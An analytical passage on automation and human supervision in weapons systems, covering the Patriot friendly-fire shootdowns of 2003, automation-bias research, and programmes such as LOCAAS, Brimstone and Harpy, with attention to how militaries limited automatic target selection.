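In August 1988, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The announcement is weaker evidence than a record of what ships later received. Fogarty also proposed that airliners stay above 25,000 feet over the Gulf, since crews were unlikely to see aircraft at that height as threats. That would have made airliners safer without relying on crews to identify them correctly.

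None of these proposals restricted automatic fire, which had played no part in the attack. The military instead drew lessons about how to present information to people and how to train them. Crowe strongly supported keeping an Aegis cruiser in the area as long as Iran had Silkworm missiles there, because he considered it the ship best able to stop them.

There is no firm evidence that the Phalanx accidents led to new rules for automatic mode or new firing arcs, the directions in which a gun may shoot. The mount can turn 150 degrees to either side, according to Fandom, so without a block it could fire at ships across most of the horizon. Blocking some directions could help prevent an accident like the Iwo Jima's, but other ships move, and a missile could approach from a permanently blocked direction. A crew could instead block a direction only during an exercise, or use "hold fire" until the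 target was clear of other ships and aircraft.

### Why ships kept automatic defences

The case for automatic fire is strongest for a gun like Phalanx. It works only at short range, so the crew has only a small area around the ship to keep clear of friendly ships and aircraft. Its targets are mostly incoming missiles, which have nobody on board. It also protects its own crew, who could die if it fails to fire in time. If someone had to approve each shot, the gun would often fire too late, and that person could add very little judgement in five seconds.

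A crew can do little once the gun is firing, though it can stop a second burst more easily than the first. It has most of its control earlier, when it judges whether an attack is likely and who else is nearby. It can err by activating the gun when it shouldn't or by leaving it in standby when it is needed, as happened on the Stark, whose Phalanx did not defend the ship.

The Phalanx's short range limits the harm an error can do. The gun can kill people on a neighbouring ship or bring down a nearby aircraft, but it can't search thousands of square miles for targets, as some of the drones in Scharre's comparison can. It is also mounted on a ship, where the crew will soon notice if something goes wrong. These features help explain why the US directive of 2012 exempted supervised defences from the senior review it required of most autonomous weapons.

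The same argument is weaker for Aegis when it fires long-range missiles at aircraft. The missiles that hit Flight 655 flew eight miles into a busy airway, where a target might have hundreds of people on board. The Department of Defense acknowledged that American naval weapons could reach targets too far away for the ship's sensors to evaluate, and could often react faster than the sensors could evaluate a target. An automatic mode can be justified during a mass missile attack over open sea, when the alternative is losing the ship. Near an airport, the crew has a much stronger reason to decide for itself whether to fire, and it needs to use whatever time it has to check the aircraft's altitude.

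## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system trusted incorrect data, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had disregarded accurate data from its own system 15 years earlier. In the first two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet.

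### From radar track to target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks it and tries to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The computer uses the object's flight profile and other clues, including whether it answers an IFF interrogation, and displays the result as a symbol. A soldier can select the symbol with a joystick to start checking it. The crew can also call up data showing whether the object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, according to *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television station's investigation (Riggs, 2004).

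Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two operating modes for the Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and thought its automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the military would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects to confuse with a target. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic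 mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to carry out each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army came to rely on the mode. It gave operators few ways to influence the system's choices beyond letting it run or stopping it.

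### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March by GMT), a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had access to American witness statements.

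The battery was there to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defence. Its screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF interrogation and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The ground crew had checked its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that Mode 4 answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The board rejected the idea that the navigator had switched the IFF off, although press accounts had blamed the crew for failing to turn it on.

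The battery also had an IFF problem, because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF unit.

The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world. A Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

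The Ministry of Defence says the battery was operating "autonomously", which here means that it had no direct link to its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

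The summary describes a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile, though it does not specify the battery's operating mode. By this account, people made the wrong decision using machine data, as in the attack on Flight 655. Patriot's computer contributed more to the error than Aegis had, because it misclassified the Tornado, whereas Aegis had measured the airliner's flight correctly.

In the American investigation, US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, and the aircraft's IFF was only one of them. Another was the route home, which planners had laid out without accounting for the Patriot batteries' positions. The Tornado's crew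 had followed the published heights and speeds.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis on the Tornado accident, resembles Perrow's work in looking beyond the failed part to its interactions with the rest of the system. The broken transponder was dangerous mainly because of the classification criteria, the missing communications link and the crew's training.

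### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radar missile, which damaged the radar. A Central Command spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no American casualties.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds, without giving a source, that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the jet as an enemy. If so, nobody was supervising the weapon, and the pilot's attack may have been the only thing that prevented another shootdown.

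The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the event only as an attack on a battery that looked like an enemy one. Its summary doesn't give the battery's mode, the F-16's IFF state or how long anyone had to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire, but a radar lock alone doesn't prove that it would have fired.

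Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot might not have known the radar was a Patriot's and "did the right thing". This event is weak evidence about automatic weapons, because a person chose the target and the missile hit it, but it suggests how one mistaken identification can lead to another. Pilots had good reason to fear a radar lock. A history by Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reports that more than a few crews had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the controllers in radar aircraft to get a Patriot to drop its lock.

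### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley writes that the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the same threat and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly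 confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". There was no hostile missile, and the Patriots shot down White's jet, killing him.

Three accounts describe what happened differently.

| | Central Command's summary | Hawley | Riggs, from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was on the screens | The Navy jet, mistaken for a missile | A false track caused by electromagnetic interference | The Navy jet, shown as a missile |
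| How the launch happened | The command centre ordered two missiles launched | An officer ordered launchers to ready, and the system fired | An officer ordered launchers up, which set off an automated launch of two missiles |
| Discipline | None warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand | Not mentioned |

The accounts of the launch are compatible if the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave an order that worked as a command to fire without meaning it as one. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby procedure was supposed to add a human decision before each launch, but here the director made the decisive choice without realising that it would cause a launch.

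The two statements about discipline may also both be true, since Central Command could have decided against a reprimand that the board had recommended. The board thought the director should have stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The accounts of what the radar detected are harder to reconcile. In Hawley's version, the interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker near the target. The seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the jet. If so, the accident would be similar to the Jagvivek's, in which a seeker also selected an object that nobody had chosen. A working IFF on the jet might also not have prevented the false track, because the track was not the jet. In Central Command's version, the missiles hit the object on the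 screens, which had been misclassified. None of the three accounts specifies whether the jet's IFF was working.

Recordings might have settled the question, but Riggs's sources told him that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. He doesn't name these sources, and he describes the Tornado inconsistently, as appearing on the radar both as a cruise missile and as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry established that it appeared as an anti-radiation missile. His report is stronger evidence for what he saw himself while travelling with the battalion before the invasion.

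In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers track an apparent ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also had trouble with false missile tracks, according to an internal Army report that he quotes. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on air defence, confirms that Patriot units in different countries did not share information about such anomalies. As a result, some of the crews and pilots who needed the Army's warnings did not receive them.

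### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, while the U.S. Army claimed nine successes in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Including the two friendly aircraft, there were 11 engagements, 18% of which were fratricides.

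This percentage is a very imprecise estimate of the system's underlying error rate. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. Even this wide range depends on a doubtful assumption, because the batteries shared software and training, and the Army changed its procedures between the two shootdowns.

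The rate looks very different when measured per sortie. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. The same kind of interval runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units could each observe many of these flights. The units therefore had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and even a very small chance of error could lead to a shootdown.

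Both rates also leave out near misses. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, only one of which is known to have ended in a launch. Some may have disappeared before the system would have fired, and crews rejected others. The number of times a person prevented a wrong attack is unknown, so it is hard to say how well human supervision worked overall.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

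In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In response, the Army Research Laboratory studied the shootdowns, with Hawley in charge. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the team's assessment contained no surprises. The crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and what research on automation suggested they might do.

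Hawley writes that crews practised what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills", and that their instructors judged them on whether they completed the procedures. He argues that crews spent too little time on ambiguous cases in which they had to work out whether the computer was right. The U.S. Army paper supports this, reporting that units concentrated on a standard qualification test, which limited their ability to carry out their actual missions. Soldiers also knew little about the settings loaded into the system or how these affected how it operated in combat.

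The soldier's task had also changed from operating the system to supervising it. A soldier who carries out each step of an engagement keeps a picture of the airspace in mind, but a supervisor has little to do for long periods and must rebuild that picture in seconds when something goes wrong. If the machine has been right every time before, checking it seems unnecessary. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

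Automation bias causes two kinds of error. People can miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without one. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the computer didn't flag and followed its wrong recommendations, even when other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

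An earlier experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) bears directly on the Patriot shootdowns. Volunteers flew a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they noticed the failures efficiently. This suggests that people who have several things to do stop watching a machine that seems dependable.

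These volunteers were not soldiers expecting a chemical attack, and the laboratory findings do not fit every detail of the shootdowns. The findings match the Tornado case fairly well, because the Army had taught that crew to trust the system and trained it too little to recognise false alarms. They fit the F/A-18 case less clearly, because soldiers in that battalion had seen many false tracks and, according to Riggs, struggled to tell them from real missiles. His sources say that the track on 2 April looked unlike any false one they had seen, and that several batteries appeared to confirm it. If so, the crews did not believe everything on their screens, but they had no reliable way to decide which tracks to doubt.

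The operators also gave too much weight to agreement between radars. If three radars each had a one in ten chance of showing a false missile, and their faults were independent, all three would show one only 1 time in 1,000. But if the same interference affected all three, their agreement would be no better evidence than a single report. The operators could not easily tell from their screens how independent the reports were.

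Hawley has an interest in this explanation because he warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and much of *Patriot Wars* is a personal account of how the Army ignored him. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached conclusions similar to his main findings about training and trust, without relying on his paper.

### What the Army changed

The fastest changes restricted who could fire. The standby order issued after the first shootdown failed within two weeks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. In 2017 any Patriot shot still needed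 Air Force authorisation.

An Army briefing on lessons from the war recommended running the systems manually instead of automatically, according to Government Executive. It also called for more use of procedures that do not depend on electronic identification, such as safe zones for friendly aircraft. Crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

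The Defense Science Board finished its work in June 2004 and published a summary in January 2005. It identified three problems:

- **Identification:** Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resources to fix it. It wanted a repair, along with extra protection such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- **Information:** The links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board wanted air defence systems to share a better picture of the airspace.
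- **Control:** Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

By December 2004, the U.S. Army had added satellite radio at battalion command centres and changed the software to identify and classify objects better. The British recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit show a warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures dealt with faults that had contributed to the accidents and did not depend on anyone staying alert for hours.

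In 2017 Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had added more oversight to decisions to fire, and instructors used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer. The Army had not adopted the training methods that researchers recommended, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. In operational tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when the test departed from the script.

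Hawley does not say how often this happened or in which tests, so we can't tell from his remark whether crews had improved. The Army kept testing the system with soldiers. One user test of a software upgrade ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. To measure progress since 2003, the Army would need to give crews similar false tracks over several years and count how many they fired at.

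### The crew as a safeguard

These shootdowns support the common conclusion that a human supervisor is a weak safeguard, but only for a supervisor who has a minute or less, sees only what the machine displays and has learned to trust it. They do not show that supervision always fails. On 2 April the symbol for the other F/A-18 also changed to a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. According to Riggs's sources, the battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data. They did not fire, and the aircraft survived.

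That battery had more time because it was further from the supposed missile. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile symbols at once and lost contact with its command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they did not trust the system. These reports come from unnamed soldiers, so they are weaker evidence than the official findings, but they are worth taking seriously because investigations concentrate on cases where supervision failed.

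Holding fire whenever in doubt would not have been safe for every crew. Suppose that ignoring a real missile would kill 50 people, while a mistaken shot would kill two. If interceptors always worked, firing would cause fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the track was a real missile exceeded 2 in 52, or about 4%. A careful supervisor with no other information would therefore fire at many false tracks. A quick check of the object's speed could greatly change that chance, so it matters whether the display makes the check easy.

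This is a reason to expect more from better design than from telling crews to be vigilant. Narrower criteria might have kept the system from classifying the Tornado as a missile. A display warning the tactical director that "ready" meant "fire" might have saved White. The Army could also give operators more options between full automation and manual control, such as letting the system engage ballistic missiles on its own but requiring an operator to approve any shot at a slower object. Such a rule would still depend on the computer measuring speed correctly, and it would not have helped if the track was entirely false.

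The evidence for training is more mixed. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt (2000) taught some participants about automation bias. Those participants became less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the computer had missed. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second soldier does not necessarily reduce errors. Since the 2003 shootdowns mainly involved wrong advice, such training might have helped, provided the crews had time to use it.

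The Patriot batteries did not fire again during the invasion, so the absence of further shootdowns does not show that the changes worked. The Army kept automatic mode, which Hawley himself considers necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles. Barring the batteries from firing without permission protected friendly aircraft immediately and required no improvement in the computer or its operators. But if a real missile had arrived before permission did, the troops below would have been undefended.

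## Search munitions and armed robots held back from use, 1990s–2010

While Patriot crews were in Iraq, the US Air Force was testing the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small munition that could fly over an area, search for military vehicles and attack one without human approval. Patriot crews had a minute or less to catch a mistake by their computer, but nobody would have been able to catch one by LOCAAS. The munition did well in tests but never entered service.

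### A munition for finding hidden launchers

The work began in 1990, according to Warwick, an aviation journalist, and the 1991 Gulf War gave it an obvious purpose. Iraqi crews drove their Scud missile launchers out of hiding, fired and quickly disappeared. Coalition aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, but researchers could not confirm even one, according to a 2007 history of guided weapons by CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. A commander who knew only roughly where the launchers were could have released many cheap munitions to search the whole area.

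An early version had no engine. A light aircraft released it 1.8 kilometres away for its third and last flight, and it picked out a Scud launcher from a group of tanks. It carried no warhead, but the manufacturer said it would have scored a direct hit.

In December 1998 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Lockheed Martin a $32.9 million contract for a powered version. The munition was meant to cost less than $30,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*. It was about 30 inches long, weighed 90 to 100 pounds and had a small jet engine that could run for half an hour.

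The seeker was a laser radar, a type of sensor described in Kosan's *United States Air Force Precision Engagement against Mobile Targets* (2001). It sweeps an infrared beam over the ground, uses the reflections to measure the distance to each point, and builds a three-dimensional image with details as small as 6 to 12 inches. Because it supplies its own light, it doesn't depend on the heat of a vehicle's engine, though heavy moisture in the air weakens the beam. The weapon's software compared the shapes in the image with those of approved targets. If it found a match, it chose where to hit the vehicle and whether the warhead should form a long rod for thick armour, a slug, or fragments for a softer target.

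Published figures for the area one munition could search range from 50 square kilometres in CSBA's history to about 160 in the CNAS paper. Fuel may explain part of the difference, because a munition that flies farther to its search area has less time left to search. The reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* gives its speed as 200 knots. At that speed, the munition would need 16 of its 30 minutes of flight to reach an area 100 kilometres away.

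### How good the recognition had to be

Kosan, an Air Force major who had tested weapons, reports that in tests the laser seeker had a 99% chance of acquiring a vehicle and a 95% chance of classifying it. These figures measure how well the seeker recognised real targets. The danger to civilians depends on how often it would accept a lorry or a bus as a target, which is q in the search-area model. Kosan says LOCAAS was meeting all its performance measures, including one for attacks on false targets, but gives no number for that one.

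A hypothetical example shows how low the error rate would have to be. Suppose the munition searches 50 square kilometres containing no real targets and two civilian lorries per square kilometre. If it mistakes one lorry in 100 for a target, it has a 63% chance of attacking one. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of no more than about one lorry in 10,000, and confirming that rate would take about 30,000 error-free encounters. The developers could collect many images by carrying the seeker on an aircraft, but a handful of free flights would provide almost no evidence about so rare an error.

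Other sensors had much more trouble. A researcher at the Air Force laboratory told Kosan that one experimental radar seeker could not distinguish a mobile missile launcher from a school bus.

Kosan's main objection would apply even to a munition that recognised vehicles perfectly. LOCAAS couldn't tell combatants from noncombatants or assess what was happening around the target. In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces had deliberately put military equipment close to civilians, knowing NATO wanted to avoid killing them. A munition that correctly identified a launcher might still have attacked it when it was surrounded by a column of refugees.

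He wanted the Air Force to buy a weapon that sent pictures back to a person, who would guide it to the target. He estimated that it would cost $200,000, more than six times the cost goal for LOCAAS. He acknowledged that a person would also make mistakes, but somebody would at least be accountable for the attack.

In *Time Critical Targeting*, another Air Force study from the same period, Marzolf also doubted that LOCAAS would be much use unless its target recognition improved, because commanders were so concerned about collateral damage. At the time, the Air Force planned to leave human guidance out of the weapon, mainly to keep the price down.

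### The data link

In March 2003, LOCAAS passed its first complete test, finding and destroying a target by itself. Lockheed Martin then added a two-way satellite link. According to CSBA, the Air Force insisted on a link so that a person could stay involved. Its officers were used to laser-guided bombs, which usually fall for less than 30 seconds and which an operator can divert during the fall by switching off the laser. They had no comparable control over a munition that searched alone for many minutes.

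Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006) report in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* that the team showed it could redirect the munition after release through a commercial satellite. One operator could monitor and control several munitions at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a flight test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in which the munition flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searched an area and reported the targets it had identified.

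The link was also meant to let the munitions serve as extra reconnaissance sensors, but the main reason for it seems to have been the wish for human control. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* gives much the same explanation as CSBA, that an attack with no option to intervene was undesirable in many situations. The change let a person supervise a munition that nobody could previously stop, at least while the link worked.

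### Why the Air Force did not buy it

In September 2006 the Air Force had still not decided whether to buy LOCAAS. CSBA expected the programme to end and blamed a "cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". CNAS wrote in 2021 that Pentagon leaders had thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, particularly if the munition searched a larger area or flew for longer. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to jam.

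Fear of hitting the wrong targets is unlikely to be the only reason, because by 2006 the Air Force was turning down a munition that had flown under an operator's control, as well as the original design. The link to the operator should have removed much of that fear. Jamming could have brought the problem back, but the designers could have had the munition abandon its attack whenever it lost contact, although this would have wasted some munitions.

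Money probably mattered too. DARPA originally estimated that each munition would cost $33,000, but by late 2005 the programme manager expected a price of around $75,000, and only if the military bought 50,000 of them, a total of $3.75 billion. CSBA still considered $75,000 a bargain beside a Tomahawk at about $950,000. Using the $33,000 estimate, Marzolf pointed out that a $300,000 cruise missile could carry only three LOCAAS, which would raise the cost of each to about $133,000, although an aircraft could deliver them more cheaply.

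Military culture is also an uncertain explanation for this restraint. CSBA itself says that the Air Force took nearly two decades after 1972 to embrace precision-guided weapons fully, and blames resistance among fighter pilots. But people chose the targets for those weapons, so reluctance to buy a new munition does not necessarily reflect a fear of machines that choose targets. In 2001 Kosan complained that the Air Force was too keen on "autonomous" weapons and was getting rid of those that a person could steer. His use of "autonomous" included bombs that fly to coordinates somebody has entered, but he did not describe an Air Force that was afraid of LOCAAS.

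The CBU-105, which the Air Force did buy, gives a better idea of how much autonomy it would accept. Deployed in 1999 and used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the weapon releases 40 small projectiles called skeets over a group of vehicles. Each skeet finds a vehicle with its own laser and infrared sensors and fires at it without approval. The Air Force was therefore willing to let a machine pick individual vehicles. But the skeets search for only a few seconds and cover about 15 acres, roughly 1/800 of the smallest figure for LOCAAS. In the example with two lorries per square kilometre, an area that size would contain a lorry only about one time in eight. The crew also has to know that enemy vehicles are there before releasing the weapon.

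This contrast is indirect evidence for CNAS's claim that the size of the search area worried people. CNAS presents LOCAAS as proof that the US military will give up a promising weapon it considers too risky, but neither CNAS nor CSBA quotes the order that ended the programme or an official who made the decision. Fear of hitting the wrong targets is a good explanation for the data link and a plausible partial explanation for the cancellation.

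### The Army's loitering missile

The US Army's Loitering Attack Munition (LAM) was part of a large modernisation programme called Future Combat Systems. The Army planned to put missiles, including LAM, in boxes that soldiers could leave on the battlefield and fire by remote command. CSBA describes LAM as essentially a version of LOCAAS adapted to these boxes.

By early 2007 the Army had evidently dropped LAM. CSBA asks whether the Army did so out of the same worry about "robots running amok" that had led the Air Force to demand a data link, but cites no Army statement saying so. The only official document CSBA cites, an Army budget paper from February 2006, put the development of LAM and a companion missile at $1.3 billion and reflected concern about what LAM would cost. On this evidence, cost is the better explanation, and LAM is a weak example of military caution about autonomy.

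### Combat drones

The services were also reluctant to buy armed drones that could replace crewed aircraft. In the early 2000s, DARPA, the Air Force and the Navy worked together on a stealthy drone that could attack air defences. The experimental X-45A flew demonstrations in 2004. Scharre, in *Army of None*, calls it the first drone designed for combat missions. The Pentagon abandoned the joint programme in its 2006 defence review, even though military budgets were growing quickly and it was sending thousands of other drones to Iraq and Afghanistan.

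Scharre attributes this to intense cultural resistance to giving combat jobs to uncrewed aircraft. The services readily accepted robots for surveillance and logistics. The Navy kept an experimental programme going, but its two X-47B aircraft carried no weapons, and it later chose to develop a drone mainly for refuelling crewed jets.

Fear of a machine choosing the wrong target can't explain much of this. In Marzolf's description, the X-45 was to send a radar image of a possible target to an operator and attack only after the operator had confirmed it. This semi-autonomous design gave people more control than the Air Force had over a HARM after launch. The drone could also fly only about 650 nautical miles from its base and return, which Marzolf thought too short for its intended missions. In its favour, it was expected to cost about $10 million, a third of the price of the new Joint Strike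 Fighter.

The services also resisted a drone that could fire only with human permission, so their resistance to LOCAAS may have come partly from a reluctance to adopt uncrewed weapons in general.

### Brimstone and the school bus

Britain put a vehicle-hunting missile, Brimstone, into service and then found that it could hardly use the weapon. Brimstone was a British redesign of the American Hellfire missile for use against large formations of tanks, and the Royal Air Force's Tornado jets carried it. According to CSIS, it entered service on 31 March 2005, about four years late, after delays to the software and to work on the aircraft.

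The original missile used a radar with a very short wavelength to scan the ground ahead, detect vehicles and classify them. A pilot could launch several at a column of tanks and turn away. Slides from the Precision Strike Association (2006), an American defence industry group, list the settings for an attack, including the target's position, the points where the missile should start and stop searching, and when it should self-destruct. These settings limited the area in which the missile could hit the wrong target. When enemy armour was massed in open country, that area was likely to contain few civilian vehicles.

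In Iraq and Afghanistan, British forces were fighting insurgents who lived and travelled among civilians. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much the same to the missile's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until the moment of impact, so crews could not use a missile that had only a fire-and-forget mode.

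Engineers added a small laser seeker beside the radar in the missile's nose. Someone now points a laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. If a child walks into view, that person can move the laser away or switch it off. FlightGlobal said the change would reduce the risk of targeting errors and collateral damage.

CSIS says the air force made its urgent request for the laser in 2007, but Army Technology says it did so in May 2008 and that the missile was deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009. Defense Media Network says the modified missiles were already in service over both countries in 2008, which fits the earlier request date better.

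Of these programmes, Brimstone is the clearest case of a weapon being changed because of concern about hitting the wrong targets. Trade-press accounts agree on the reason for the change, which Britain paid for during a war, but they do not quote the rules of engagement or mention any accident with the original missile. The seeker was no worse at recognising vehicles than before, but the air force was now fighting a different kind of war from the one it had bought the missile for.

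The laser also made the missile more useful, so the air force had reasons to want it that were unrelated to protecting civilians. The manufacturer's *Brimstone datasheet* (MBDA, 2025) recommends laser guidance alone for stationary targets that reflect little or no radar energy, which the original missile would have struggled to find. For fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, the missile uses laser and radar together.

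Britain kept the missile's older fire-and-forget mode. The datasheet still lists it for attacking several targets at once, and crews can choose the mode that suits the situation. Adding the newer mode let the air force restrict automatic target selection where civilians were nearby and keep it for a war against tanks. It also made the crew's judgement more important, because the missile will accurately hit a civilian vehicle if the crew mistakes it for an insurgent one.

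Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, of the British defence research company QinetiQ, had anticipated this problem in general terms. They wrote that fully autonomous seekers would reduce the operator's workload, but that it would be hard to ensure enough confidence in such a weapon to use it under tight rules of engagement. They worked on how to make sure that the seeker found the target somebody had designated.

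### Harpy and the advantage of hunting radars

Not every military held back. Israel has sold its Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that Scharre compares with the HARM, to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China has reportedly copied it.

Harpy's targets are easier to identify than those of LOCAAS because a radar has to transmit to work. A receiver can measure the signal's frequency, the length of each pulse and the gap between pulses, then compare them with the known patterns of military radars. A parked tank sends out no such signal, so a seeker has to recognise it by its appearance. That changes with the viewing angle and turret position, and trees or nets may hide part of the vehicle. There are also far more civilian vehicles than civilian radars.

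In the earlier example, LOCAAS had a 63% chance of attacking a lorry when it searched 50 square kilometres containing 100 lorries. Suppose a radar-hunting weapon searches the same area, which holds only one civilian radar that resembles a military one, and its seeker also accepts one wrong object in 100. The chance of a wrong attack is then 1%. Over an area 20 times as large, with 20 such radars, it would be about 18%. The two seekers are equally good, and the risks differ only because there are fewer objects that the radar-hunter could confuse with its target.

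A weapon that targets only radars can still be unsafe in some places, because airports, merchant ships and friendly forces also use radar. Harpy's sales show that several governments accepted these risks, or at least thought the weapon worth having, but they are not evidence of how often it would hit the wrong target in a war.

An easier target wasn't always enough to get such a weapon into service, either. The United States developed its own loitering radar-hunter, Tacit Rainbow, and cancelled it. Scharre doesn't say why, but he suggests that militaries have bought few weapons of this type partly because commanders, like McGrath with the TASM, don't want to waste one where there may be no target. This objection is much stronger for a million-dollar missile than for a $75,000 munition.

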